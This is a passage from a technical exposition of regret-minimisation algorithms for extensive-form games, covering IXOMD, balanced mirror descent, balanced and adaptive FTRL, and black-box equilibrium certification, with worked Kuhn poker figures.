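| Bias on the comparison's loss | $X\iota/(2\gamma)$ | $X\sqrt{AT\iota}$ |
| Starting distance | $X\log A/\eta$ | $X\sqrt{HAT\log A}$ |
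| Movement between episodes | $\eta HTXA+\eta H^2\iota/(2\gamma)$ | $X\sqrt{HAT\log A}$, plus a term without $T$ |

The regret is therefore of order $X\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms and powers of $H$. If both players run IXOMD, the conversion from regret to equilibrium implies that they reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after order $(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

In Kuhn poker with a million hands and $\delta=0.01$, the constants are $\gamma=0.0014$ and $\eta=0.0004$, and the full bound is about 62,400, which is 0.062 per hand, or a quarter of a chip. If the same bound holds for both players, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 156 million hands. The earlier figure of 2.9 million left out logarithms, powers of $H$ and numerical constants, which clearly matter in a game this small. The theorem covers the worst case, though, and actual play may converge much faster.

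### What the learner does not need to know

The proof requires only that the opponent choose $\nu^t$ before the episode begins and that the entries of $\ell^t$ lie between 0 and 1. The first condition makes the unbiased estimate correct on average given everything that happened before. The bound therefore holds whatever the opponent does, even if the game changes between episodes. An earlier bandit algorithm by Farina and colleagues, which a later section covers, also handles such changes, but its regret bound holds only in expectation.

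The learner doesn't need a list of infosets in advance either. It can start with an empty table and add each infoset the first time it visits it. On that first visit, it has to know which actions are available, and it plays them with equal probability. After $T$ episodes it has visited at most $TH$ infosets, so the table has at most $\min(TH,X)\cdot A$ entries.

The learning rate does not depend on $X$ either, and $\gamma$ depends on it only through the logarithm $\iota$. A learner that knows only $T$, $H$ and $A$ can set $\gamma=1/\sqrt{2TA}$ and still have regret of order $X\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms. If it knows only $T$, it can set both the learning rate and $\gamma$ to $1/\sqrt T$, and the order becomes $XA\sqrt T$.

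IXOMD can therefore run in a game with far more infosets than it will ever visit. Its regret bound is vacuous in that case, because regret can never exceed $HT$ and the bound is larger than $HT$ until $T$ is at least of order $X^2A/H^2$.

### Where the extra factor comes from

Kozuno and colleagues conjectured that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{XAT}$. If so, their regret bound is too large by a factor of $\sqrt X$, and the corresponding bound on the number of episodes needed to reach a given accuracy is too large by a factor of $X$.

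The constant $\gamma$ balances two biases, and $\eta$ balances the starting distance against the movement. The excess arises because $X$ appears in both terms of each balance, as the table shows. At the best compromise, the sum of the two terms is of the order of the square root of their product, so the regret contains a full factor of $X$.

The two copies of $X$ bound different quantities. In the starting distance and the comparison's bias, $X$ bounds the number of infosets a single policy can play towards, which is large if chance and the opponent have many possible moves. In the other terms, $X$ bounds the sum of $p^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)$ over all infosets, which is large if the learner's own actions lead to many different infosets. When every action in the tree leads to the same number of infosets, the product of these two quantities is only about $X$, up to powers of $H$. In that case, the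 same proof would give a bound of order $\sqrt{XAT}$ if its constants were tuned to these quantities.

IXOMD uses the same $\gamma$ everywhere, which is a problem when the tree is uneven. Suppose $x_1$ has 100 actions that each lead to their own infoset, and one more action, R, after which chance picks one of 100 other infosets. Ignoring $A$ and the logarithms, the two terms with $\gamma$ are $100\gamma T$ and $1/\gamma$ for the infosets behind the 100 separate actions, so the best choice is $\gamma=0.1/\sqrt T$. For the infosets behind R, they are $\gamma T$ and $100/\gamma$, and the best choice is $\gamma=10/\sqrt T$. If each part of the tree had its own constant, the terms would sum to $20\sqrt T$ in each part. With a single $\gamma$, the total is roughly $100\gamma T+100/\gamma$, which is at least $200\sqrt T$. The same problem arises with the learning rate.

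Bai and colleagues removed the extra factor by adjusting both constants to the shape of the tree, as the next section explains.

### When the learner sees every loss

Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024) prove in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* that dilated entropy is close to the best possible regulariser when the learner sees the entire loss vector after each episode. This feedback is common when a computer plays both sides of a game whose rules it knows.

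With full feedback, the learner needs no estimates, and the regret of mirror descent is at most $\sqrt{2DT/\kappa}$. Here $D$ is the largest distance from the starting policy to any other policy, as measured by the regulariser, and $\kappa$ is how strongly the regulariser curves. A flatter regulariser gives a larger bound because it lets the policy change more in each update.

It was hard to prove that dilated entropy curves enough. Early results needed extra weights, which were larger at infosets with more of the tree below them. *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (2017) found better weights, which improved the convergence rate of equilibrium computation by a factor of at least order $b^dd$ in a game with depth $d$ and an average of $b$ branches per move.

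Fan and colleagues show that equal weights are enough with a different measure of the change in a policy. Earlier analyses added up the changes in all the entries of the sequence form. The new measure weights the change in each final action by the probability that chance and the opponent let the learner reach it, then takes the largest sum over all their possible behaviours. Mutually exclusive infosets, like $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, therefore no longer all count in full at the same time.

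The resulting regret bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln|\mathcal V|}$ for total payoffs between 0 and 1, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of corners of the polytope of sequence forms. The five-infoset tree has two corners with L and eight with R, so the bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln10}$, or about $2.1\sqrt T$. With 30 infosets after R, it rises only to about $6.4\sqrt T$. These bounds require the learner to start from the policy that minimises the regulariser. In the five-infoset tree, this policy plays R with probability 0.8 because eight of the ten corners play R.

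They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. If the payoffs are random, past episodes contain no useful information, but some fixed plan will look good in hindsight by luck. Every algorithm therefore has regret of at least order $\sqrt{nT\log A}$, where $n$ is the largest number of final actions that one plan can play towards and every infoset has $A$ actions. The number $\ln|\mathcal V|$ is at most of order $n\log A$ if no action after the first step leads to exactly one further infoset, and at most a logarithmic factor larger in general. No regulariser can have a much better ratio of distance to curvature, because it would give regret below this lower bound.

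Fan and colleagues caution that dilated entropy may not remain optimal when the learner must estimate its losses from samples. Under trajectory feedback, the estimates can be as large as $1/\gamma$, and the bound $\sqrt{2T\ln|\mathcal V|}$ does not apply to them.

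## Exploring in proportion to the size of the game tree

Bai and colleagues use Balanced OMD to remove the extra factor of $\sqrt X$ from IXOMD's regret bound. Balanced OMD adjusts the learning rate and the IX constant at each infoset. Fiegel and colleagues then reduce the dependence on $H$ with Balanced FTRL. Both algorithms need to know the shape of the learner's tree in advance.

### Why uniform play explores badly

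A uniform learner plays every action equally often, regardless of how much of the tree lies behind each one. In the five-infoset tree, it spends half its episodes at $x_2$, while $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ share the other half. If R led to 30 infosets, $x_2$ would still get half the episodes, and each of those 30 would get a sixtieth on average.

The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose a player decides up to ten times in a row whether to stop or go on, and has only forced moves after stopping. An episode can end in 11 ways, because the player can stop at any of the ten decisions or go on every time. A player that chooses uniformly at random at each decision tries each action at the tenth decision only once in 1,024 episodes on average.

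*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (2020) suggests choosing each action in proportion to the number of final actions it can lead to. The player then continues with probability 10/11 at the first decision, 9/10 at the second, and so on down to 1/2 at the tenth, so each of the 11 endings has probability 1/11. In general, this strategy gives every final action a sequence-form weight of at least 1 divided by the number of final actions.

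### One balanced policy for each layer

The learner suffers losses at every step, not only the last. Bai and colleagues therefore define a separate balanced policy for each step, or layer, $h$. Let $C_h(x,a)$ be the number of infosets at step $h$ that can follow action $a$ at infoset $x$, and let $C_h(x)$ be the sum of these numbers over the actions at $x$. At an infoset $x$ of step $k$, the balanced policy for layer $h$ is

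$$\mu^{\star,h}_k(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}C_h(x,a)/C_h(x)&\text{if }k<h,\\[0.5ex]1/A&\text{if }k\ge h.\end{cases}$$

For the last layer, this is the same as the 2020 strategy if every infoset has $A$ actions.

Which action should be explored more can depend on the layer. Suppose L leads to one infoset at step 2 and ten at step 3, while R leads to three at step 2 and six at step 3. The balanced policy for layer 2 plays R with probability 3/4, but the one for layer 3 plays it with probability 6/16.

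In the five-infoset tree, one second-step infoset follows L and three follow R. The balanced policy for layer 2 therefore plays L with probability 1/4 and R with probability 3/4, and then chooses uniformly between a and b.

| Second-step actions | Uniform weight of each | Balanced weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| The two actions at $x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| The six actions at $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ | 1/4 | 3/8 |

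If R leads to its three infosets equally often, each second-step infoset now gets a quarter of the episodes.

### The balancing property

For every policy $\mu$ of the learner and every layer $h$,

$$\sum_{x,a}\frac{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)}{\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)}=X_hA,$$

where the sum runs over the infosets and actions of step $h$, and $X_h$ is the number of infosets there.

In the example, $X_2A$ is 8. A policy that plays L and then a has a single nonzero weight at step 2, so the sum is $1/(1/8)=8$. A policy that plays R and then a has a weight of 1 at each of three infosets, so the sum is $3\times1/(3/8)=8$. Dividing by the uniform weights instead gives 4 for the first policy and 12 for the second.

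The proof works backwards from step $h$. The balanced policy is uniform there, so dividing by its last factor multiplies each term by $A$. The probabilities $\mu_h(a\mid x)$ at each infoset add up to 1, so each infoset contributes $A$ times the ratio of the two policies' weights at its parent $(x',a')$. This parent has $C_h(x',a')$ infosets directly below it, which together contribute

$$A\;C_h(x',a')\;\frac{\mu_{1:h-1}(x',a')}{\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h-1}(x',a')}.$$

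The last factor in the denominator is $C_h(x',a')/C_h(x')$. Dividing by it replaces the count $C_h(x',a')$ with $C_h(x')$, which doesn't depend on the action. We can then sum over the actions at $x'$, whose probabilities under $\mu$ again add up to 1, and repeat the argument one step higher. At the top, only $A\sum_{x_1}C_h(x_1)=AX_h$ is left.

The sum bounds the variance when a learner uses episodes played with one policy to estimate the loss of another. With episodes from the balanced policy, this bound is the same for every policy the learner might evaluate. With episodes from uniform play, it is three times as large for policies that play R as for those that play L. Bai and colleagues note that the sum for uniform play can be as large as $X_hA^h$. With ten steps and two actions per infoset, that is 512 times the balanced value.

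There is also a shorter proof, which uses an imaginary opponent. After each of the learner's actions, this opponent picks the next infoset in proportion to the number of layer-$h$ infosets behind it. Write $p^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x)$ for its contribution to the probability of reaching $x$. In the example this is 1 for $x_2$ and 1/3 for each of the other three infosets. The counts cancel along every path, so

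$$\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)\;p^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x)=\frac1{X_hA}.$$

Against this opponent, the balanced policy therefore plays every action at step $h$ equally often. By the same equation, the balancing sum equals $X_hA$ times the total probability of all the actions at step $h$ when $\mu$ plays the imaginary opponent. That total is 1, so the sum is $X_hA$.

### Balanced OMD

Balanced OMD does not play the balanced policies. The learner plays its own current policy, as in IXOMD, and uses the balanced weights only to set the constants at each infoset. After an episode, it estimates the loss of each action it played by

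$$\tilde\ell^t(x,a)=\frac{1-r^t_h}{\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)+\gamma\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)}$$

and sets all other estimates to zero. It then minimises $\eta\langle\mu,\tilde\ell^t\rangle+D^{\mathrm{bal}}(\mu\|\mu^t)$, where the balanced dilated divergence is

$$D^{\mathrm{bal}}(\mu\|\mu')=\sum_{h}\sum_{x,a}\frac{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)}{\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)}\log\frac{\mu_h(a\mid x)}{\mu'_h(a\mid x)}.$$

Without the division by $\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}$, this would be the divergence of IXOMD. The division gives each infoset its own learning rate, $\eta\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)$, which is the same for all its actions. An infoset in a large part of the tree gets a higher learning rate and a larger IX constant. It shares the episodes with many other infosets, so the learner has to take larger steps on each visit.

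The full procedure is:

1. Start from the uniform policy.
2. Play an episode with $\mu^t$ and compute the estimated losses $\tilde\ell_1,\dots,\tilde\ell_H$ along the path.
3. Set $\beta_h=\eta\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)$ for each step and $Z_{H+1}=1$. For $h=H,\dots,1$, compute
$$S_h=e^{-\beta_h\tilde\ell_h}\,Z_{h+1}^{\,\beta_h/\beta_{h+1}},\qquad Z_h=1-\mu_h+\mu_hS_h,$$
where $\mu_h$ is the probability with which the learner played $a_h$, and the power of $Z_{H+1}$ is simply 1.
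4. At each visited infoset, multiply the probability of the played action by $S_h/Z_h$ and divide the other probabilities by $Z_h$. Leave all other infosets unchanged.

This takes time of order $HA$ per episode, like IXOMD. The exponent $\beta_h/\beta_{h+1}$ converts between the learning rates of two consecutive steps. The quantity $-\log Z_{h+1}/\beta_{h+1}$ acts as an estimate of the loss incurred after step $h$, and the update at step $h$ adds it to the loss of the action $a_h$.

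In the five-infoset tree, take $\eta=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.2$. Multiplied by the uniform second-step weight of 1/4, they give the constants 0.1 and 0.05 of the earlier IXOMD example. The local learning rate is 0.2 at $x_1$, 0.05 at $x_2$ and 0.15 at $x_3$. Starting from the uniform policy, one episode with a loss of 1 at the second step changes the probabilities as follows:

| Episode | Algorithm | New probability of the second action | New probability of the first action |
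|---|---|---|---|
| L, then a at $x_2$ | IXOMD | 0.417 | 0.462 |
| L, then a at $x_2$ | Balanced OMD | 0.455 | 0.414 |
| R, then a at $x_3$ | IXOMD | 0.417 | 0.462 |
| R, then a at $x_3$ | Balanced OMD | 0.387 | 0.432 |

IXOMD reacts the same way to both episodes. Balanced OMD changes its play less at $x_2$ and more at $x_3$. The learner visits $x_1$ in every episode, and Balanced OMD also changes its play more there because the balanced policy for layer 1 gives each first action a weight of 1/2.

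Bai and colleagues set

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{XA\log A}{H^3T}},\qquad\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{XA\,\iota}{HT}},\qquad\iota=\log\frac{3HXA}{\delta},$$

and prove that the regret is at most $7\sqrt{H^3XAT\iota}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If both players run the algorithm, the averages of their policies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after order $H^3(XA+YB)\,\iota/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

In a small game, the gain over IXOMD is modest. For a million hands of Kuhn poker with $\delta=0.01$, adding up the terms in the proof gives a regret bound of about 54,000, compared with 62,400 for IXOMD.

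Researchers have also used the balanced policy beyond two-player zero-sum games. Bai and colleagues show that when several players all run Balanced OMD, they approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint policies from which no player gains by switching to a fixed policy. The number of episodes needed depends on the largest $X_iA_i$ among the players. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) targets stronger kinds of correlated equilibrium and collects data with policies that switch between the balanced policy and the current one. *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* uses the same balancing property for a stronger notion of regret, which compares the learner's play with systematic modifications of that play.

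### Where the proof loses the factor of X

The proof splits the regret into the same parts as the IXOMD proof. The noise term is unchanged, and the improvement comes from the bias on the learner's own loss and from the movement between episodes.

In IXOMD, the learner's bias can reach $\gamma XA$ per episode. In Balanced OMD, each entry of the loss vector adds at most $\gamma\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)\,\ell^t(x,a)$ to the bias. Summed over layer $h$, this bound equals $\gamma$ times the loss that the balanced policy would incur at that step, and that loss is at most 1. The total bias is therefore at most $\gamma H$ per episode, regardless of the number of infosets.

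The bias on the comparison policy's loss does not increase to offset this. The IX lemma bounds the overestimate for each pair by order $\iota/(\gamma\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a))$. Weighting these bounds by the comparison policy gives exactly the balancing sum, so the total is at most $XA\iota/\gamma$. The starting distance is at most $XA\log A$ for the same reason.

In the earlier example of an uneven tree, 100 actions each lead to their own infoset, and another action, R, leads to 100 more. The balanced policy gives each of the 100 actions a weight of 1/200 and R a weight of 1/2. If we again ignore $A$ and the logarithms, the two bias terms become $\gamma T$ and $200/\gamma$, which add up to about $28\sqrt T$ when $\gamma=14/\sqrt T$. With a single constant for the whole tree, they added up to at least $200\sqrt T$. The local IX constants are $0.07/\sqrt T$ behind the 100 actions and $7/\sqrt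 T$ behind R, close to the $0.1/\sqrt T$ and $10/\sqrt T$ that suited the two parts separately.

The movement between episodes was the hardest part to bound. In IXOMD, $Z_1$ is an average of $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$ over random choices along the path. This no longer holds when the learning rate varies from infoset to infoset, and $Z_1$ has no simple formula. Bai and colleagues instead treat $\log Z_1$ as a function of the $H$ estimated losses and expand it to second order. The first-order part is the learner's own estimated loss, which cancels in the regret. The second-order part is at most

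$$\frac{\eta H}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\bigl(\text{estimated loss at step }h'\text{ of }\mu^{\star,h}\text{ up to step }h\text{, then }\mu^t\bigr).$$

Each term in the double sum is the estimated loss of a real policy at a single step, so the true loss is at most 1. The sum has fewer than $H^2$ terms, so the movement per episode is of order $\eta H^3$. The corresponding bound for IXOMD uses the unweighted sum of all loss entries, which can be of order $XA$. In the first episode of the two-episode example, the second-step entries sum to 2.1 without weights and 0.54 with balanced weights.

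### Following the regularised leader

Balanced FTRL is a version of follow-the-regularised-leader. The "leader" is the policy with the smallest total estimated loss so far. Following it exactly would be unstable, because a single large estimate could change the whole policy. Follow-the-regularised-leader therefore adds a convex penalty:

$$\mu^t=\arg\min_\mu\Bigl\{\langle\mu,\tilde L^{t-1}\rangle+\frac1\eta\Psi(\mu)\Bigr\},\qquad\tilde L^{t-1}=\sum_{k<t}\tilde\ell^k.$$

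Mirror descent uses only the latest estimate and stays close to the previous policy, while follow-the-regularised-leader uses all the estimates and stays close to the policy that minimises $\Psi$. For entropy regularisers with fixed learning rates, the two methods produce the same policies if they start from the same one. The advantage of Balanced FTRL over Balanced OMD therefore comes from its choice of $\Psi$.

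### The balanced transition kernel

Fiegel and colleagues build $\Psi$ from one imaginary opponent for the whole game instead of one per layer. Let $A^\tau_x$ be the number of actions at infoset $x$ and everywhere below it. The balanced transition kernel $p^\star$ chooses the next infoset in proportion to this number:

$$p^\star_0(x_1)=\frac{A^\tau_{x_1}}{A_{\mathcal X}},\qquad p^\star_h(x_{h+1}\mid x_h,a_h)=\frac{A^\tau_{x_{h+1}}}{\sum_{x'}A^\tau_{x'}},$$

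where the sum runs over all infosets that can directly follow $(x_h,a_h)$. It counts actions because infosets can have different numbers of them.

Write $p^\star_{1:h}(x)$ for the product of these probabilities on the way to $x$. Then, for every policy $\nu$ of the real opponent,

$$\sum_{x}A_x\,\frac{p^{\nu}_{1:h}(x)}{p^\star_{1:h}(x)}=A_{\mathcal X},$$

where $A_x$ is the number of actions at $x$ and the sum covers the entire tree. In the five-infoset tree, $p^\star_{1:h}$ is 1 at $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 1/3 at the other three infosets. The first two contribute 2 each. The other three contribute $6$ times the sum of the real probabilities of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ after R, which is 1. The total is 10, whatever the opponent does.

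The proof follows this total down the tree by assigning each infoset $x$ the amount $A^\tau_x\,p^\nu_{1:h}(x)/p^\star_{1:h}(x)$. The amounts at the first step add up to $A_{\mathcal X}$. At each infoset, the proof sets aside the share that belongs to the infoset's own $A_x$ actions. By the definition of $p^\star$, the rest equals the sum of the amounts assigned to the infosets below it at the next step. Nothing is left over at the last step, so the shares set aside across the tree add up to $A_{\mathcal X}$.

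For any policy $\mu$, the products $p^\star_{1:h}(x)\,\mu_{1:h}(x,a)$ at each step form a true probability distribution, unlike the sequence form itself. Balanced FTRL applies an ordinary entropy to each of these distributions:

$$\mu^t=\arg\min_\mu\Bigl\{\langle\mu,\tilde L^{t-1}\rangle+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac1{\eta_h}\Psi_h\bigl(p^\star_{1:h}\,\mu_{1:h}\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The IX constant at $x$ is $\gamma_h/p^\star_{1:h}(x)$. In the example, it is three times as large at $x_3$ as at $x_2$, the same ratio as in Balanced OMD.

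However, Balanced OMD starts from uniform play, while Balanced FTRL starts from the policy that minimises the regulariser. With Shannon entropy and the same learning rate at both steps, this policy plays R with probability 0.634. The first layer alone would give a probability of 1/2, and the second layer alone would give 3/4.

### Shannon and Tsallis entropy

Fiegel and colleagues analyse two choices of $\Psi_h$. For a distribution $w$ over the infosets and actions of a step, the Shannon version uses $\sum w\log w$ and the Tsallis version uses $-\sum w^q$ with $q$ between 0 and 1. With suitable constant learning rates and $\gamma=\sqrt{H\iota/(2A_{\mathcal X}T)}$, where $\iota$ is now $\log(3A_{\mathcal X}/\delta)$, their regret is at most

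$$\bigl(c+3\sqrt{2\iota}\bigr)\sqrt{HA_{\mathcal X}T}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $c$ is $\sqrt{2\log A_{\mathcal X}}$ for Shannon entropy and $\sqrt{2/(q(1-q))}$ for Tsallis entropy. The best choice of $q$ is 1/2, which gives $c=\sqrt8$. Two players who both run either version reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in order $H(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithms, a factor of $H^2$ fewer than the guarantee for Balanced OMD.

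Tsallis entropy removes a logarithm from $c$, but the term $3\sqrt{2\iota}$ is larger and appears in both bounds. In Leduc poker, a small poker game with 1,092 total actions per player, the factor in brackets is 17.9 for Tsallis entropy and 18.9 for Shannon entropy when $\delta=0.01$. In Kuhn poker, the Shannon bound is smaller.

Their computing costs differ far more. The Tsallis version has to solve a convex optimisation problem with $A_{\mathcal X}$ variables after every episode. The Shannon regulariser can be rewritten as a dilated entropy with learning rate

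$$\frac{\eta}{(H-h+1)\,p^\star_{1:h}(x)}$$

at an infoset $x$ of step $h$. Its updates therefore change the policy only along the visited path, in time of order $HA$. For a slightly better guarantee in large games, the Tsallis version does much more work per episode.

The leading terms of the three regret bounds, apart from the common noise, are:

| Source of the regret | IXOMD | Balanced OMD | Balanced FTRL, Shannon |
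|---|---|---|---|
| Bias on the learner's loss | $\gamma TXA$ | $\gamma TH$ | $\gamma TA_{\mathcal X}$ |
| Bias on the comparison's loss | $X\iota/(2\gamma)$ | $XA\iota/\gamma$ | $H\iota/(2\gamma)$ |
| Starting distance | $X\log A/\eta$ | $XA\log A/\eta$ | $H\log A_{\mathcal X}/\eta$ |
| Movement between episodes | $\eta HTXA$ | $\eta H^3T$ | $\eta TA_{\mathcal X}/2$ |
| Regret after tuning, without logarithms | $X\sqrt{HAT}$ | $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$ | $\sqrt{HA_{\mathcal X}T}$ |

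The constants $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are scaled differently in each column, so individual entries can't be compared across columns. Tuning makes the two terms with $\gamma$ equal and the two terms with $\eta$ equal, so the regret depends only on the product of each pair. For the terms with $\eta$, this product falls from order $HX^2A$ to $H^3XA$ and then to $HA_{\mathcal X}$.

Balanced FTRL avoids the factor of $H^2$ in the movement term. Its regulariser is a sum of functions that each depend on one sequence-form entry, so the proof can bound the movement one entry at a time, without the double sum over pairs of steps. A visited pair $(x,a)$ contributes at most $\eta/(2\,p^\star_{1:h}(x)\,\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a))$. The learner visits the pair with probability $p^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)\,\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)$, so the factor $\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)$ cancels in expectation. The expected movement per episode is therefore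 at most $\eta/2$ times the sum in the kernel's balancing property, or $\eta A_{\mathcal X}/2$.

For a million hands of Kuhn poker, the terms in this proof add up to about 47,000 with Shannon entropy.

### Removing the last factor of H

If every infoset has the same number of actions $A\ge2$, the tree grows at least $A$-fold with every step. Most of it then lies in the last few layers. Fiegel and colleagues show that layer $h$ contributes at most $A^{h-H}A_{\mathcal X}$ to the balancing sum, so the early layers can afford larger constants:

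$$\gamma_h=\sqrt{\frac{A^{H-h}\,\iota}{2A_{\mathcal X}T}},\qquad\eta_h=\sqrt{\frac{2A^{H-h}\log A_{\mathcal X}}{A_{\mathcal X}T}}.$$

With this tuning, the contributions of the layers shrink geometrically from the last step back to the first. Instead of the factor $\sqrt H$, the main terms contain the sum

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(h-H)/2},$$

which is at most 3.4 for $A=2$ and 1.5 for $A=10$, however long the game is. The regret of the Shannon version is then of order $\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}T}$ up to logarithms, and two such learners need order $(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

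The gain is small in short games with few actions. With two actions per infoset, the sum falls below $\sqrt H$ only if the game has at least 12 steps, whereas two steps are enough with ten actions.

The argument fails if the number of actions varies. In the stop-or-go example, forced moves make up much of the tree, and the number of final actions grows by only one with each extra decision. A later section explains why some dependence on $H$ is unavoidable in such games and how close all these rates are to the best possible.

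### What the learner has to know

Both balanced algorithms require knowledge of which infosets can follow each action, but not of the transition probabilities, the rewards or the opponent's infosets. In poker, for example, the rules specify the possible cards and the legal bets, which is enough to compute the counts.

Computing the kernel $p^\star$ takes one pass through the learner's tree, from the last step to the first, in time of order $A_{\mathcal X}$. Learning takes much longer. The regret bound of Balanced FTRL is vacuous until it falls below $HT$, which in Kuhn poker takes about $200A_{\mathcal X}/H$ episodes of $H$ steps each, or about 200 steps for every action in the tree. This ratio is larger in bigger games.

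Getting access to the tree can be harder than counting its parts. A learner that can only play episodes cannot do this count, because it has no list of the infosets it has not yet reached. IXOMD can run without such a list. Kozuno and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to find a good exploration policy without knowing the game's structure.

The counts can also be misleading when some infosets rarely occur. If the opponent always plays so that R leads to $x_3$, the balanced weights still treat R as though it led to three infosets. According to Fiegel and colleagues, the ideal weights would use the real opponent's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. The balanced kernel replaces these probabilities with a fixed choice that gives acceptable bounds against every opponent. The next section describes an algorithm that estimates the probabilities during play.

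## Learning with an unknown tree or poorer feedback

Adaptive FTRL, the second algorithm of Fiegel and colleagues, does not need to know the tree in advance. It sets its constants from estimates made during play, whereas Balanced FTRL sets them by counting actions.

### Estimating the tree during play

The estimates concern $p^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)$, the contribution of chance and the opponent to the probability of reaching $x$. As with the losses, Adaptive FTRL divides each visit by the learner's own probability $\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)$ plus an IX constant:

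$$\tilde p^t(x,a)=\frac{1}{\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)+\gamma^t(x,a)}\quad\text{if the learner visited }x\text{ and played }a,$$

and zero otherwise. Write $\tilde P^t(x,a)$ for the sum of these estimates over the first $t$ episodes, and $\tilde P^t(x)$ for its average over the actions at $x$. Episode $t$ then has four steps:

1. Set the IX constants and the learning rates from the totals so far:
$$\gamma^t(x,a)=\frac{\gamma}{1+\tilde P^{t-1}(x,a)},\qquad\eta^t(x)=\min_{x'}\frac{\eta}{1+\tilde P^{t-1}(x')},$$
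where $x'$ ranges over $x$ and all the infosets below it.
2. Choose the policy that minimises the total estimated loss plus a dilated divergence from the uniform policy, in which each infoset $x$ has the weight $1/\eta^t(x)$.
3. Play the episode.
4. Compute the estimates $\tilde\ell^t$ and $\tilde p^t$ along the path, both with the constants $\gamma^t$, and add them to their totals.

The minimum in step 1 ensures that the learning rate never decreases down the tree, which the proof requires. An infoset never visited has a total of zero, so it cannot lower the minimum, and the learner does not need to know that it exists. After each episode, the constants change only at the infosets visited in that episode, so the update takes time of order $HA$.

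In the five-infoset tree, with a million episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the recommended values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are both about 646. Suppose the learner starts with the uniform policy, plays R, arrives at $x_3$, plays a and suffers a loss of 1. Its estimate of that loss is only $1/(0.25+646)=0.0015$, but because the learning rate is large, the probability of a at $x_3$ still falls from 0.5 to 0.27. With the constants recommended for IXOMD, it would fall only to 0.4996. Adaptive FTRL therefore changes its policy sharply at first and more gradually at infosets it has visited often.

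The learning rates also adapt to the opponent. If the learner kept playing uniformly and R led to $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ equally often, the learning rate at $x_3$ would end up about three times as high as at $x_2$. If R always led to $x_3$, the two rates would end up roughly equal. The balanced algorithms would keep the ratio at three to one in both cases.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of Adaptive FTRL is at most

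$$6H\sqrt{\iota'\upsilon A_{\mathcal X}T},\qquad\iota'=\log\frac{3A_{\mathcal X}T}{\delta},\quad\upsilon=1+\log_2(1+T).$$

This is $\sqrt H$ times the bound for Balanced FTRL, up to logarithmic factors. Two such learners reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after on the order of $H^2(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so not knowing the tree increases the number of episodes by a factor of $H$. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

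The learner still needs $A_{\mathcal X}$ to set $\eta$ and $\gamma$. It can start with a guess and double it whenever it proves too small, which raises the regret bound by only a constant factor.

IXOMD doesn't need the tree either, but its guarantee requires more episodes than Adaptive FTRL's by a factor of at least $\min(X,Y)$, up to logarithms. However, the logarithms and constants are large. For a million hands of Kuhn poker with $\delta=0.01$, the regret bound is about 892,000 for Adaptive FTRL and 62,400 for IXOMD. The bound for Adaptive FTRL is almost vacuous, because the regret cannot exceed a million. With two steps, two actions per infoset and a billion episodes, Adaptive FTRL has the smaller bound only if the tree has more than about 2,600 infosets.

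### Building a model of a fixed game

Adaptive FTRL estimates only what it needs to set its constants, but a learner could instead try to reconstruct the game. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, do this with a simulator that must start every play from the beginning of the game. Their algorithm controls both players and sees every state on the path, including the hidden cards. At each state, the simulator lists the available moves and gives a range that contains every payoff still possible.

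The algorithm builds a partial copy of the game tree. After each episode it adds the states on the path, along with everything directly below them, and updates the observed frequencies at the chance moves. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the payoffs. A part of the tree that it has not explored gets the range from the simulator. A chance move that it has seen $n$ times widens the bounds in each direction by the payoff range below that move, multiplied by

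$$w=\sqrt{\frac{k\log2+\log(2t^2C)}{2n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes of the move, $t$ is the number of episodes so far and $C$ is the number of chance moves in the copy. With probability at least $1-2/t^2$, the resulting bounds on the expected payoff are correct for all pairs of policies at once.

To certify a pair of policies $(\mu,\nu)$, the algorithm then computes the most that any policy could earn against $\nu$ under the upper bounds, and the least that $\mu$ could earn against any policy under the lower bounds. If these two numbers differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then $(\mu,\nu)$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the real game, whatever the players do at infosets outside the copy.

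In Kuhn poker, the deal is the only chance move and has six outcomes. Once the copy contains every possible line of play, only the probabilities of the deals remain uncertain. After 10,000 hands, $w$ is 0.034, so an equilibrium of the copy has a certified gap of 0.068. Certifying a gap of 0.01 takes about 630,000 hands. Two Balanced FTRL learners are guaranteed to reach that gap after about 88 million hands, but they never see each other's cards.

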